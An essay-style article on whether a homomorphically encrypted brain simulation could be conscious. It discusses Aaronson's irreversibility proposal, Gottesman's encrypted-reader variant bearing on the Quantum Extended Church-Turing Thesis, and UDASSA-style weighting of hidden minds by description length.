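If the four values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the formula reduces to xy, which is AND. If they are 0, 1, 1 and 0, it reduces to x + y, which is XOR. A machine that has only ciphertexts of the six bits does the same additions and multiplications in both cases, so an onlooker can't tell which gate it has computed. More encrypted bits can select which earlier results go into each gate, which hides the wiring too.

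| Can an onlooker without the key tell... | Readable program | Encrypted program |
|---|---|---|
| that the program simulates a brain? | Yes | No |
| which ciphertexts stand for which neurons? | Yes | No |
| whose brain it is and what it is thinking? | No | No |
| whether the data describe a living brain at all? | No | No |
| how long the run takes? | Yes | Yes |

In the talk, Aaronson said that to anyone in our galaxy the computation would look like a reshuffling of gobbledygook. In many schemes, that description fits a single ciphertext, but it fits the whole run less well. If the machine stores two ciphertexts and their sum, anyone can see how the three numbers are related, and anyone with the program can check that each state of the machine leads to the next. So the intuition that nobody could tell the hidden mind from a hidden weather forecast depends on the program being encrypted too.

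Even the version with the readable program is strange, because the machine would carry out exactly the same instructions for exactly as long if the encrypted data were all zeros or came from a scan of a dead brain. Someone who has studied every line of the simulator still can't tell whether it is simulating anyone.

The readable program also creates a moral problem. Strangers can see from it which ciphertexts stand for which nerves, and they can encrypt new values with the public key. They could therefore give the simulated person pain signals, or make a thousand copies of the run, without ever learning who that person was.

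### If the encrypted brain is conscious

A computational functionalist has a good reason to say that the encrypted brain is conscious. The key maps the states the machine goes through onto those of the brain simulation, and it would still do so if the machine had started in a different state. On this view, the key is needed only to find out what the simulated person is thinking.

A commenter in the forum thread defended this with a story about a company that employs encrypted simulated minds. Each human employee carries the key to one of them. Two of the minds, Alice and Charlie, have the same architecture, and both are trying to work out whether they are conscious. When Charlie finishes, his decrypted answer is a new and convincing proof that he is. But Alice's key got wet and stopped working, so her answer is gibberish. Nothing about her machine has changed, and the commenter concluded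 that Alice was still conscious but could no longer prove it.

The story is a good argument that damaging a key can't end a mind that already existed, but it is less helpful for deciding whether there was a mind in the first place. The commenter assumes that Charlie has a convincing proof, but no one knows what such a proof would look like, and a program without any experience could also print "yes".

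Another commenter compared the machine to a brain, which looks like a wobbly lump of meat to anyone who knows no neuroscience. When the puzzle was discussed online again in 2017, someone added that he couldn't decrypt his own brain either, since he wasn't aware of what his neurons were doing. These comparisons show that a mind doesn't need to be able to read its own hardware. But neuroscientists can gradually find out what a brain's signals mean, while no efficient study of the machine will reveal anything about the hidden person's thoughts if the encryption is secure.

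The cost of this answer is that minds may exist where no feasible investigation could find them. With an encrypted program, two machines could do the same visible work, one with a person inside and one with a weather forecast, and nobody nearby could tell which was which. It would then be hard to say how many minds there are or how much each of them counts. (One commenter in the thread proposed giving a mind less weight the longer its key is.)

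### If it is not conscious

Denying that the encrypted brain is conscious avoids the problem of undetectable minds, but a functionalist who denies it has to explain what the encryption removed. The 2017 discussion included an awkward case in which someone hands over an encrypted scan of their brain, and another person computes a year of its activity and returns the result, still encrypted. The owner decrypts it and continues the simulation in readable form. If the simulation included surroundings, the simulated person now remembers a year of meals, conversations and perhaps a toothache. If there was no experience during the encrypted run, the person remembers pain that nobody felt, and the memory is the same as it would have been after a readable run.

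People who think no computer simulation is conscious can accept that the encrypted run is not conscious, because they would say the same about the readable run. Functionalists will find this much harder to accept. They usually regard the differences between the two runs, which are how the machine represents the brain's states and how much extra arithmetic it does, as irrelevant to the mind.

### If it needs the key

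A compromise is to say that the simulation is conscious only if the key is available, or only if somebody uses it.

Suppose a readable copy of the key has to exist somewhere. If that copy is in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, then smashing it would immediately end an experience here, although no physical effect of the smashing could reach the machine for 2.5 million years. If the key has to be nearby, someone has to say how near and why that distance matters. (A 2025 argument, *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, begins with the key nearby and then moves it away by steps.)

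Requiring actual decryption leads to other problems, which came up in the 2017 discussion. Would decrypting at the end be enough? Would decrypting at every step make a difference? What would happen if someone skipped some of the steps, or deleted the key before the run began?

If someone decrypts only the final state, the experience can hardly take place during the decryption, because in a compact scheme decrypting a result takes the same small amount of work whether the run covered a second or a year. The experience would have to take place during the run, yet whether it did would depend on whether someone later decrypted the result. If the owner of the key decided at the last moment not to decrypt it, the simulated person would not have experienced that year at all.

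Decrypting at every step avoids this, but then the decrypted states have no effect on later steps, because the machine computes each new ciphertext from earlier ciphertexts. The decrypted states are like Chalmers's videotape of a life, in which no frame produces the next one. It would be odd if making such a tape gave the machine a mind it otherwise lacked. And if someone decrypted only every tenth step, the simulated person would end up with the same memories as with full decryption, so those memories could not show whether nine tenths of the experience had been missing.

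### Aaronson's proposal

Aaronson was tempted by a different response, that running the right computation isn't enough. But he thought anyone who says this has to name a physical difference between a brain and a computer. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, he wrote that Searle's appeal to the brain's "biological causal powers" restates the problem. He praised Penrose for at least naming a difference. Penrose holds that structures in neurons called microtubules are sensitive to physical effects that no computer can reproduce. Aaronson didn't believe that, and had suggested something more modest in the 2014 talk.

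He suggested that a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into large, stable records. The physical process is decoherence, in which a quantum system leaves traces of its state in its surroundings, so that its different possible histories can no longer interfere. The amplification must also be part of how the system works. A laptop gives off heat, which is irreversible for all practical purposes, but the results of its calculations don't depend on the microscopic details.

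Aaronson made this more precise with the idea of a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has such a layer if an outside observer could, in principle, obtain a description of it that meets three conditions:

- Obtaining the description doesn't destroy the system.
- Given knowledge of the surroundings, the description predicts very accurately what the system will do.
- Any quantum uncertainty appears in the description only as random noise with known statistics.

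Aaronson proposed that a conscious system must lack a clean digital abstraction layer. In a laptop, the transistor voltages provide such a layer. A Geiger counter has one too, because anyone can build a second counter whose clicks follow the same statistics, even though nobody can predict the next click.

Nobody knows how much detail a prediction or copy of a brain would require. A map of someone's neurons and the strengths of their connections might be enough to predict what that person does. Or a good copy might require details, such as the states of a neuron's sodium channels, that nobody could measure without ruining the original. If those details went down to the quantum level, the no-cloning theorem would apply, which rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. A longer essay by Aaronson, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), uses the name "freebits" for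 the microscopic ingredients that could make people's decisions unpredictable to outsiders, even as probabilities. Neither work treats the brain as a quantum computer; in both, thinking still comes from the ordinary activity of neurons.

He admitted that he had no convincing direct argument for the proposal. Its appeal was that it would settle many puzzles at once. The brain simulation that runs three times would contain three minds if and only if the runs amplified different microscopic events. The lookup table would have a mind only if someone built it without a clean layer. And having a scan of one's brain emailed to a computer on Mars would be no reason to agree to die on Earth, because the copy's microscopic state would have no direct causal link to the original's.

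### Does the proposal rule out the encrypted brain?

Aaronson was more tentative about the encrypted brain. He said it "might no longer work", because we can't assume that the microscopic fluctuations being amplified are encrypted. They happen "in the clear", he said, which inevitably leaks information. He didn't develop the argument further, and it isn't obvious how to complete it.

An ordinary computer running the encrypted simulation fails Aaronson's test because the ciphertexts in its memory form a clean digital layer, which anyone can copy exactly without the key. The same computer would also fail if it ran the simulation unencrypted, so its failure doesn't depend on encryption or leaks. In the comments below the talk, Aaronson agreed that every existing digital computer has such a layer.

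The remark about leaks makes more sense for a machine in which the simulated brain depends on microscopic events. Suppose a detector turns each event into a bit b, which the machine then encrypts and adds to the hidden state m of a simulated neuron. Anyone near the detector can read b, so information does leak. But someone who sees that b is 1 learns only that the neuron has switched, not whether it is now on or off. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a known bit and add it to the neuron's state, so doing this can't reveal m if the scheme is secure.

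Aaronson might mean that the amplification has to leave readable records of the brain's activity, such as which neurons fired. Those records would reveal the thoughts, so the simulation would no longer be encrypted in any useful sense. But his proposal as stated requires only stable records that people can copy, and a ciphertext meets that requirement.

A better reason to think that the encrypted brain fails his test is that its hardware has to keep its digits stable, which also makes them easy to copy. He counts a computer with a quantum random number generator as having a clean layer, because an observer can treat the noise as an input from outside, and the same seems true of a machine with a detector. To be like the brain he has in mind, the machine would need microscopic events that disturb the parts doing the computing. FHE doesn't tolerate that well, because it works on exact numbers,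 and random changes to their digits soon produce ciphertexts that decrypt to nonsense.

The proposal excludes the encrypted brain only because it excludes digital simulations in general. Someone who accepts it has given up computational functionalism and no longer needs to decide whether a mapping that nobody can find is enough for a mind to exist.

The encrypted brain also separates two things that Aaronson's test combines: how easily outsiders can copy a system and how well they can predict it. People without the key can copy the encrypted computation and compute its future states in advance, but they can't tell what the simulated person will decide.

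### Objections to irreversibility

In principle, a large quantum computer could simulate a mind using only reversible steps. Aaronson's proposal implies that this mind would have no experience. A commenter who signed as wolfgang asked whether the computer would suddenly become conscious if a single photon then escaped from it into the expanding universe, never to return.

Aaronson replied that irreversibility is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and that one photon surely wouldn't matter because it carries away so little information. That leaves open how many photons would. Another commenter preferred to think that irreversibility gives degrees of consciousness, not a sharp boundary, and Aaronson called this a very fair reaction.

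Wolfgang then added a mirror to the example. A radioactive device decides, with even odds, whether the mirror sends the photons back, which keeps the computation reversible, or lets them escape for good. Aaronson answered that the computer is probably unconscious either way, because the fact that someone could have kept it reversible suggests that it has no mind. He accepted the alarming consequence that if aliens could seal off the Earth and make everything on it reversible, then humans were never conscious, even if the aliens never came. He added that it would be saner to say that, since we are conscious, his view would be wrong if the aliens could do this. He doubted that they could, because real mirrors would fall apart or leak information long before anything reversed itself.

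A similar objection applies to whole universes. The equations of quantum mechanics are reversible, so in a sealed universe every process would eventually undo itself, and by Aaronson's standard nothing there could be conscious. He replied that our universe doesn't seem to be sealed. Its expansion is accelerating, so light carrying traces of what we do can travel too far to ever return, and he speculated that this is what makes events truly irreversible. If cosmologists found that he was wrong about this, he would give up the proposal rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

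This means that to be certain whether something is conscious now, one might have to wait billions of years to see whether the traces of its activity return. Aaronson also accepted this, but thought it wasn't as bad as it sounds, because consciousness presumably plays no role in the fundamental laws of physics, so those laws would not have to refer to the future. But his view is much like the claim that decryption at the end of a run decides whether there was any experience during it. Anyone who rejects that claim because a present pain can't depend on later events has the same reason to reject Aaronson's view.

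A commenter in the forum thread illustrated this with an example. Alice is a person simulated on a quantum computer, and her thinking constantly passes disorder, or entropy, into another part of the computer called Alice's Room. After a while, a random quantum event decides whether the Room releases the entropy into space or the operators run everything backward to the start. Everything up to that moment is the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to say that Alice was conscious in one but not the other.

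Aaronson's answer about the mirror suggests that he would call her unconscious in both cases. The commenter thought she was conscious in both, because her thinking is locally irreversible, whatever happens to the entropy later. This seems the better version of the idea, since it doesn't depend on the distant future. But ordinary computers are also locally irreversible, so only their clean digital layer would distinguish them from brains.

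One reader of the talk objected that a digital copy of a person fascinated by consciousness would talk about it just as the original did. If the copy has no experience, the original's reasons for talking about experience seem to have nothing to do with having any. Aaronson agreed that the copy would talk this way, but replied that people could run the code on a second computer, get the same answers and trace how the program produced them. He predicted that they would eventually regard the copy as no more conscious than a book. If the copy were encrypted, people without the key could still rerun the code but could not follow its reasoning.

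Another reader proposed an experiment, which Aaronson extended. Researchers would raise AI systems without ever mentioning the problem of consciousness, and see whether the systems came up with it themselves. Aaronson agreed that if they did, and still talked about it as humans do after learning that anyone could copy them, the idea of a fundamental difference between humans and machines would be much weaker. But he guessed that learning they could be copied would change the systems' opinions about consciousness almost beyond recognition, though he wasn't sure how.

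Several people at the workshop told Aaronson they would accept his view if he made it relative to the observer. On this version, aliens who can copy, predict and rewind us shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious. Aaronson said he was fine with this. Drucker's puzzle would then have no single answer. Someone with the key, who could read and predict everything, should regard the simulated person as an automaton, but another person inside the same simulation should not. The answer is less clear for people without the key, who can copy and rewind the run but can't predict the simulated person's thoughts.

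Aaronson described the talk as entertainment and said that he certainly didn't know the proposal to be correct and was defending it more from intellectual obligation than from conviction. In 2016, he still treated it as an open question whether anyone could ever copy and predict a person without killing them. If that proved possible, he said, his friends in AI would feel vindicated, but they would still have to deal with cases like the encrypted AI whose only key is in another galaxy.

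## Uploading a reader into the encryption: Gottesman's version of 2022

In July 2022, Aaronson described a version of the puzzle in which someone enters the encryption to read something she can't read outside it. He credited this version to Daniel Gottesman, a quantum computing theorist, who had suggested it during a discussion about black holes.

### Alice and the encrypted emails

Alice has some top-secret emails that somebody has encrypted with FHE. She has the public key but not the decryption key. If the encryption is secure, even a quantum computer would not help her read the emails in any reasonable time. So she tries something else:

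1. She has her brain scanned and uploaded to an ordinary computer, which presumably destroys the original.
2. The computer uses the public key to encrypt the program that simulates her brain.
3. It then runs the encrypted brain on the encrypted emails, so that it simulates Alice reading them.

If an encrypted simulation can be conscious, Alice now has the experience of reading the emails in plain text.

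In the whole-number scheme with the secret key 101, an email can change the state of Alice's brain without anyone using that key. Suppose 712 is the ciphertext for a 1 in one of the emails, and a simulated neuron in Alice's visual system is off. To encrypt the neuron's 0, the computer adds two numbers from the public key, 305 and 913, and gets 1,218. If the neuron should switch whenever a 1 arrives, the computer adds 712 to 1,218 and gets 1,930. This is 11 more than a multiple of 101, and 11 is odd, so the neuron is now on.

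Ordinary encryption would not allow step 3 because, as Aaronson told a reader, the encrypted program and the encrypted emails would not interact. Alice also has to use the same public key as the emails, because in the schemes described earlier, adding two ciphertexts made for different keys gives a number that neither key can reliably decrypt.

### Why Alice can't bring the answer out

Simulated Alice can say what she has read, but her words leave the simulation as ciphertexts. Programming the computer to pause as soon as she knows the answer and then try to display it would not help. Scanning a brain, encrypting it and running it are all efficient steps, so if they produced anything visible that depended on the contents of the emails, the whole procedure would be an efficient attack on the encryption.

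It would be easy to tell Alice the decryption key. The computer already has an encrypted copy for bootstrapping, and it can show her this copy the same way it shows her the emails, so she would see the key in plain text. One reader of the post suspected that nobody inside could learn the key, because she could then use it to signal to the outside. But if the scheme has circular security, Alice still couldn't signal, because outsiders would see nothing they couldn't have computed from the public data.

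Alice can leave if she forgets what she read. On a quantum computer, someone could run the simulation backward, which would undo her memories of the answer. On an ordinary computer, someone could restart her from an unencrypted copy of the original scan, if one still existed, and that copy would never have seen the emails. The forum post *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* raised a similar question about whether a simulated person's torture happened if someone later reverses it. Under Aaronson's 2014 proposal, Alice would have experienced nothing, because others can rewind her.

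The owner of the emails could decrypt Alice's brain and bring her out with her memories intact. But the owner could also read all her thoughts, which is a serious drawback of encrypting oneself with someone else's public key.

### Susskind's simulated black hole

Gottesman proposed his scenario in response to an apparent problem for the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis. The original Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can do any computation that a physical system can. The extended thesis adds that it can do so efficiently. Most researchers think the extended thesis is false, because quantum computers can factor large numbers efficiently and ordinary computers apparently can't. The quantum version therefore holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate all of nature. If so, no physical process can efficiently solve a problem outside BQP,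 the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently.

Some physicists use theses of this kind to judge theories. Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026), in *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*, showed that if gravity were classical while matter was quantum, a device could efficiently solve search problems thought to be too hard even for quantum computers. They took this as evidence that gravity is quantum too. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) objects that there is nothing inherently wrong with new physics making hard problems easier. In this dispute, at least, a violation of the thesis would mean that the device's user gets the answer to a hard problem.

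Black holes seemed to threaten the thesis in a stranger way. The argument relies on the AdS/CFT conjecture, according to which a certain kind of universe with gravity can be described equivalently as a quantum system without gravity on its boundary. The translation between the two descriptions, which physicists call the dictionary, seems easy to apply to most of the universe but extremely hard to apply to the inside of a black hole.

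Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani (2019), in *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality*, gave evidence for this. They imagined disturbing the boundary system several times at random and argued that, without knowing the pattern of disturbances, nobody could efficiently tell how long the system had been evolving. In a simplified model, the work needed to distinguish its state from a random one doubles with every two further disturbances. In the description with gravity, however, the elapsed time corresponds to the volume of a wormhole inside the black hole, which is much more obvious. They concluded that either the dictionary is exponentially complex or the thesis fails in quantum gravity.

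The physicist Leonard Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, pointed out that someone who jumped into the black hole could quickly learn things about the inside that would take exponential time to work out from the boundary. He proposed limiting the thesis to systems that can still communicate with the boundary, which excludes anyone who has fallen in. He also predicted that there is no efficient way to get such an answer out.

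In a talk in May 2022, Susskind discussed a simulated version of this, though Aaronson, who was on the panel afterward, at first thought it involved a real black hole. The quantum state that Alice has to analyze describes an entire universe that she isn't in. To enter it, she has to upload her brain to a quantum computer, which combines her state with that of the other universe and simulates her falling into the black hole. She then sees at once what nobody could efficiently work out from the original quantum state.

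### Gottesman's case as a reductio

The encrypted emails give the same result without gravity or quantum mechanics. In both cases, Alice can enter the simulation easily, but returning with the answer is hard. If the simulated black hole refuted the thesis, an ordinary computer running FHE would refute it too. But a quantum computer can efficiently simulate an ordinary computer, including every ciphertext in its memory, so the thesis holds for everything the machine does. The only remaining argument against the thesis is that Alice is inside the simulation and has learned something. Aaronson called Gottesman's argument a reductio ad absurdum, although Gottesman had not, and concluded that the question had moved from physics to the philosophy of mind. Susskind replied under the post that he agreed with Gottesman and that the thesis, correctly formulated, is not violated.

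The analogy is imperfect because AdS/CFT seems to have no decryption key, as Aaronson noticed when answering a reader. The reductio still holds, since Alice has no key in either case. In *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (2024), Akers, Bouland and colleagues explored the analogy further by constructing a translation that is fully known but behaves like encryption, in that it is easy to operate on the hidden state but hard to learn what that state is. The key still exists, but in a part of the system that is too hard to reach. They left open whether AdS/CFT itself is a form of FHE.

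Holography would threaten the thesis if the person inside could report back. Wang, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Learning with errors may remain hard against quantum holographic attacks*, examined an attack of this kind on a version of learning with errors, the problem behind many FHE schemes. Someone in the universe with gravity would measure the size of a certain surface and, depending on the result, make a change that people at the boundary could detect. Wang and colleagues calculated that a sufficiently precise measurement would take exponentially long, so the attack does not break the encryption or refute the thesis.

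### Does it matter that Alice is conscious?

A reader, ppnl, suggested sending in a simulated Mars rover instead of Alice. The rover would record the answer and be as unable as Alice to send it back, so it was unclear what her consciousness added. Aaronson replied that with a rover, nobody would be tempted to say the thesis had failed, because only what outside observers can measure would matter. But ppnl wasn't tempted to say so in Alice's case either. When Aaronson asked whether ppnl, if desperate for the answer, would go through the procedure and expect it to work, ppnl said yes, but added that the rover would succeed too.

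ppnl seems to be right about outsiders' computing power. *Complementarity and the unitarity of the black hole S-matrix* (2022) considers an observer who sends a robot into a black hole and later measures the radiation that comes out. Under the paper's assumptions, this doesn't let the observer do anything efficiently that an ordinary quantum computer couldn't.

If any agent could be the one to see the answer, hard problems would be too easy to "solve". A quantum computer could try every possible solution in superposition and create an agent to look at the result only in the branches where the guess was right. Nobody would accept that as a solution, so Aaronson concluded that the person who asked the question has to see the answer. It is obvious who that person is with a normal computer, but with Gottesman's it depends on whether the encrypted reader is still Alice.

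Another reader pointed out that this is a question about identity, not consciousness. If the scan leaves the original Alice unharmed, she still knows nothing about the emails, even if her copy vividly experiences reading them. Drucker's puzzle is only about whether there is such an experience, regardless of whose it is.

It might be easier to believe that the reader is Alice if she could enter the encryption one neuron at a time, as in Chalmers's replacement argument. Someone called Zeb objected that she would lose contact with each neuron as soon as it was encrypted. The other neurons could still use the public key to send it signals, but they couldn't read its replies. Aaronson suggested keeping the decryption key until all the neurons were encrypted, then throwing it away before the simulated reading began. But as Zeb said, someone who has the key can read the emails, which leaves no hard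 problem to solve.

A better arrangement would have the owner of the emails translate between the two kinds of neuron, so that Alice never has the key. Her behavior would stay the same throughout, and anyone persuaded by Chalmers would have a similar reason to think she is conscious at the end. The owner could then take the key away without changing anything inside the machine.

### Encrypting everyone

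If Alice hasn't solved the problem, it may be because she can't tell anyone the answer. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) suggests that the thesis should apply only when two observers can separate, meet again and compare how efficient their computations were. But the physicist Matt Leifer had already asked, in a comment on Aaronson's post, what would happen if everyone on Earth, or everyone who wanted to know the answer, entered the encryption too and could learn it from Alice. Aaronson replied that it might depend on whether there is any consciousness inside the encryption.

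Gottesman thought the thesis would hold in this case too. He replied that the hard task is decrypting information about the message, not learning it, and that the two are normally the same but differ here. He added that cryptographers often discover that a definition of security doesn't mean quite what they thought, and that this case probably had no practical importance.

His answer is better than the one about communication because it still works when nobody is left outside the encryption. The definition of security concerns procedures that start with public data and end with a readable answer. Encrypting the whole population doesn't provide such a procedure, because the computer's memory contains only ciphertexts before, during and after the conversation with Alice. If the computer has shown Alice the key, she can decrypt the emails inside the simulation, but it is still hard to get the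 text into readable form in the computer that is running her.

### Contents that only an insider can use

Because simulated Alice uses the contents of the emails, it is harder to say that they mean nothing until somebody finds the key than it is to say this about the hidden data in Drucker's version. If she writes replies and the owner later decrypts them, they will answer the right questions. Yet no efficient observer without the key could have distinguished her encrypted replies from encrypted nonsense.

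This doesn't prove that anyone experienced reading the emails. An encrypted spam filter would also respond to their contents, and few people would call it conscious. The replies show that the information is available to something inside the encryption, but only someone who already accepts computational functionalism can infer that this is a conscious subject. (Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, denied that encrypted Alice would experience anything unless she knew the key or could break the encryption.)

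For a functionalist, the case is awkward for any test of computation based on how useful a system is to outsiders, such as the one Aaronson applied to a waterfall in 2011. People without the key can't use the machine to read the emails, however long they watch it. But Alice needs no translation, because the computer delivers the text to her simulated eyes in the same code as the rest of her brain. This difference between what she knows and what outsiders can work out also matters for physicalism, the subject of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*.

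## Counting hidden minds by how hard they are to find, 2014 to 2025

If the encrypted brain is conscious, minds can exist where nobody could ever find them. Two formal proposals take into account how hard a mind is to find. One gives each mind a weight that shrinks as the instructions for locating it get longer, so an encrypted mind counts, but perhaps for very little. Under the other, by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, whether a program is running depends on what an agent knows about the link between the program and the physical world.

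### Weighing a pattern by its shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will output it.

The universal distribution turns these lengths into probabilities. Suppose someone feeds random bits, as a program, to a universal Turing machine, which is an abstract computer that can run any program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L. The measure of a string x is the probability that the machine outputs it:

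m(x) = Σ 2^−L(p),

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x, and L(p) is the program's length. Short programs dominate the sum, so the measure is roughly 2^−K, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. One extra bit halves it, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million.

The programmer Hal Finney applied this to observers in *Summary of UDASSA*. The name stands for the universal distribution plus the "absolute self selection assumption", under which each of us should treat our present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely to be drawn. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had suggested the idea on a mailing list by 1999. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, he later gave it up for a different approach.

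Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, applied Dai's idea to a puzzle much like Searle's wall. In a vat of water as big as a brain, billions of molecules collide in the time a neuron takes to fire. Someone can pick out a few of these collisions that form a pattern identical to the firing of a person's neurons. But the instructions for picking them out would in practice need to include a full simulation of the brain, so the vat adds almost nothing to the measure of that person's experience.

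Finney (2008), in *Re: MGA 1*, roughly estimated that a short program for one moment of someone's experience would be tens of thousands of bits long. The program would start a universe with simple laws, run it for a while, go to a certain place and time, and record the neural activity there according to simple rules. The raw data of that activity would take billions of bits, and a program that used a rock instead of a brain would have to contain the whole pattern itself. This account still allows Putnam's mapping, but the rock contributes almost nothing to it.

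Finney raised an objection to his own view in 1999. A pattern is the same whether or not noise surrounds it, so it seems odd that being easy to find should matter to an experience. He replied that people who already give more weight to patterns from short programs have no reason to object to giving more weight to patterns that are easy to find. That seems right, but anyone who finds the objection convincing can also use it against giving more weight to patterns from short programs.

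### The claim of 2014

In the 2014 forum thread about Aaronson's talk, a commenter used a prior based on description length to answer Drucker's puzzle. He wrote that the encrypted mind is conscious and that its measure falls exponentially with the size of the decryption key.

He gave no calculation, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose a program of L bits can pick out a brain simulation that runs in readable form. To pick out the same simulation in encrypted form, the program also needs a decryption procedure and the key. The procedure is short and the same for everyone. A random 128-bit key, however, adds about 128 bits, so the measure falls by a factor of

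2^−128 ≈ 3 × 10^−39.

In UDASSA, exact copies add to the measure, so about 3.4 × 10^38 encrypted copies would count for as much as one readable run.

Keys in real schemes can be much longer than 128 bits. In the whole-number scheme with the security parameter at 128, the key has 16,384 bits. The factor is about 10^−4932 if all of those bits are random, but it is 10^−39 again if the owner generates them from a random 128-bit seed, even though the intended level of security is the same.

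It is unclear whether these numbers support the claim that the encrypted mind is conscious. A reader of Aaronson's 2022 post, commenting as phi, suggested using the Kolmogorov complexity of the mapping to separate encrypted minds from waterfalls. Decrypting a mind takes a key and a fairly simple algorithm, whereas reading a mind into a waterfall takes as much information as describing the whole person. The encrypted brain does very well by that standard, because 128 bits is tiny compared with the billions needed for a waterfall or a rock.

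But if each bit halves the weight, a 128-bit key reduces it by a factor of 2^128. Finney discussed a woman whose brain works normally even though thousands of its neurons have failed, because cosmic rays happen to make them fire at the right moments. If the best scanning program also tracked the signals passing between neurons, he thought, it would probably need at least hundreds of extra bits to read her brain properly. Her contribution would then fall by a factor of at least 2^100, and he concluded that we would have to think of her as a zombie, a being that behaves normally but has no experience. The same reasoning would make a person encrypted with a 128-bit key a zombie.

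### A short program that finds the key

The calculation above assumes that the program must contain the key. With FHE it doesn't, because the machine's public data normally determine the key. The program can instead contain instructions to try every possible key in order and use the first one that fits the public key.

For the small example with the public numbers 305, 408 and 913, the search would start at 65 and reach the answer, 101, on the 19th try. The instructions would be much longer than a key this small, but they hardly grow as the key gets longer. They might save little or nothing for a 128-bit key, depending on the programming language, but they would save nearly the whole length of a random 16,384-bit key.

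So the 2014 claim is wrong if measure depends on description length alone. The penalty for encryption can't exceed the length of the search instructions by much, however long the key is. Destroying the public data wouldn't restore it, because the machine needs the evaluation key to keep running. Under UDASSA as Finney described it, then, the encrypted brain would have nearly the standing of a readable one. (A recording of a brain encrypted with a one-time pad would be more like the rock, since its key is as long as the data and no search could identify it.)

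### Charging for time

The search program is short but hopelessly slow. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through all 2^128. Finney had suggested in 1999 that programs might count for less if they take longer to produce their output, and the computer scientist Leonid Levin had already proposed a standard way to do this in the 1970s. The cost of a program is then

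length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

Searching through 2^128 keys takes about 2^128 steps, which adds a penalty of 128 bits. Writing the key into the program adds the same penalty.

However, the logarithm applies to the total number of steps, and Finney's program simulates a universe before it searches for anyone's brain. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. If the program already needs that many steps, another 10^38 or so for the search makes no noticeable difference to the logarithm, and the penalty disappears again. To restore it, we have to take the physical world as given and penalize the search separately.

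The result also depends on which kind of computer does the searching. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a general method for speeding up searches, needs only about 2^64 steps, which would make the encrypted person count about 10^19 times as much. There may be faster attacks that nobody has discovered. The weight depends on the best program there is, whether or not anyone has found it, so discovering a faster attack would correct estimates of the weight without changing the weight itself.

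### Where someone keeps the key

If searching carries a separate penalty, the location of the readable key matters. Finney (2004), in *Re: Is the universe computable*, had discussed a physical marker that helps locate a simulation. The marker raises the simulation's measure because a shorter program can find it, and knocking the marker down removes the increase.

A note with the key on it would work the same way. Picking out one cubic centimeter in a room of 100 cubic meters takes about 27 bits, because the room contains 10^8 of them. A program that has already located the computer could therefore find the note for 27 bits, plus some rules for reading it, instead of 128. If the note is farther away, there are more places to choose from. Beyond about 43 million kilometers, less than a third of the distance to the Sun, pointing to the right cubic centimeter takes more than 128 bits, and it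 is cheaper to write out the key. (A convenient landmark could shorten the directions.)

| Case | Extra bits, length only | Extra bits, with a charge for searching |
|---|---|---|
| Readable simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted, key on a note in the same room | At most about 27 | About 27 |
| Encrypted, key in the Andromeda galaxy | Length of the search instructions, or 128 if that is less | About 128 |
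| Rock | Billions | Billions |

This improves on the proposal that the key must be nearby for the simulation to be conscious. It doesn't have to justify a sharp boundary, and smashing a key in Andromeda doesn't change the person's weight, because the shortest program wasn't using that key. But carrying the note from the room to the Moon would divide the person's weight by more than 10^24 without changing anything in the computer.

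### What a weight of 10^−39 would mean

The weight could be a probability. Suppose someone makes two copies of your brain and runs one in readable form and the other encrypted. If you should expect the future with the higher measure, as *Summary of UDASSA* recommends, you can be practically certain of finding yourself in the readable run. But if the encrypted run is the only one, you have no other future to expect, and the rule doesn't settle whether your experience continues as usual or whether being encrypted is almost the same as dying.

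Alternatively, the weight could measure how much to care about a mind. Eight billion encrypted people would then together matter about 2 × 10^−29 times as much as one person outside. On this view, moving everyone on Earth into the encryption, as Matt Leifer imagined, would be morally close to killing them all, although their lives inside would go on exactly as before. But an encrypted toothache, if anyone feels it, presumably hurts as much as any other, and it is hard to see why it should matter less because of where the sufferer is.

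Other results make it doubtful that measure tracks anything people care about. Finney found that a detailed recording of a brain might contribute vastly more measure than the brain itself, because a recording lasts and a program can specify less precisely when to look at it. This is close to the opposite of Chalmers's view that a videotape of a life doesn't think. UDASSA also seems to imply that a simulation has twice as much measure on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick as on one whose parts are one atom thick, because there are twice as many atoms to read it from.

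Choosing the universal Turing machine is also a problem, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a machine with a particular encrypted person's key built in, and the penalty would vanish for that machine. *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, a 1999 mailing-list post, recounted this objection to a similar proposal. It also recounted the objection that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so under such a proposal no program could reliably detect consciousness.

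King and Ravid (2023) note in *UDASSA* that the theory's likelihoods can differ from those of a rival assumption by a limited amount, which depends only on how complicated the rival is. This limit is helpful for patterns billions of bits long, but less so here, because translating between two machines could easily take more than 128 bits.

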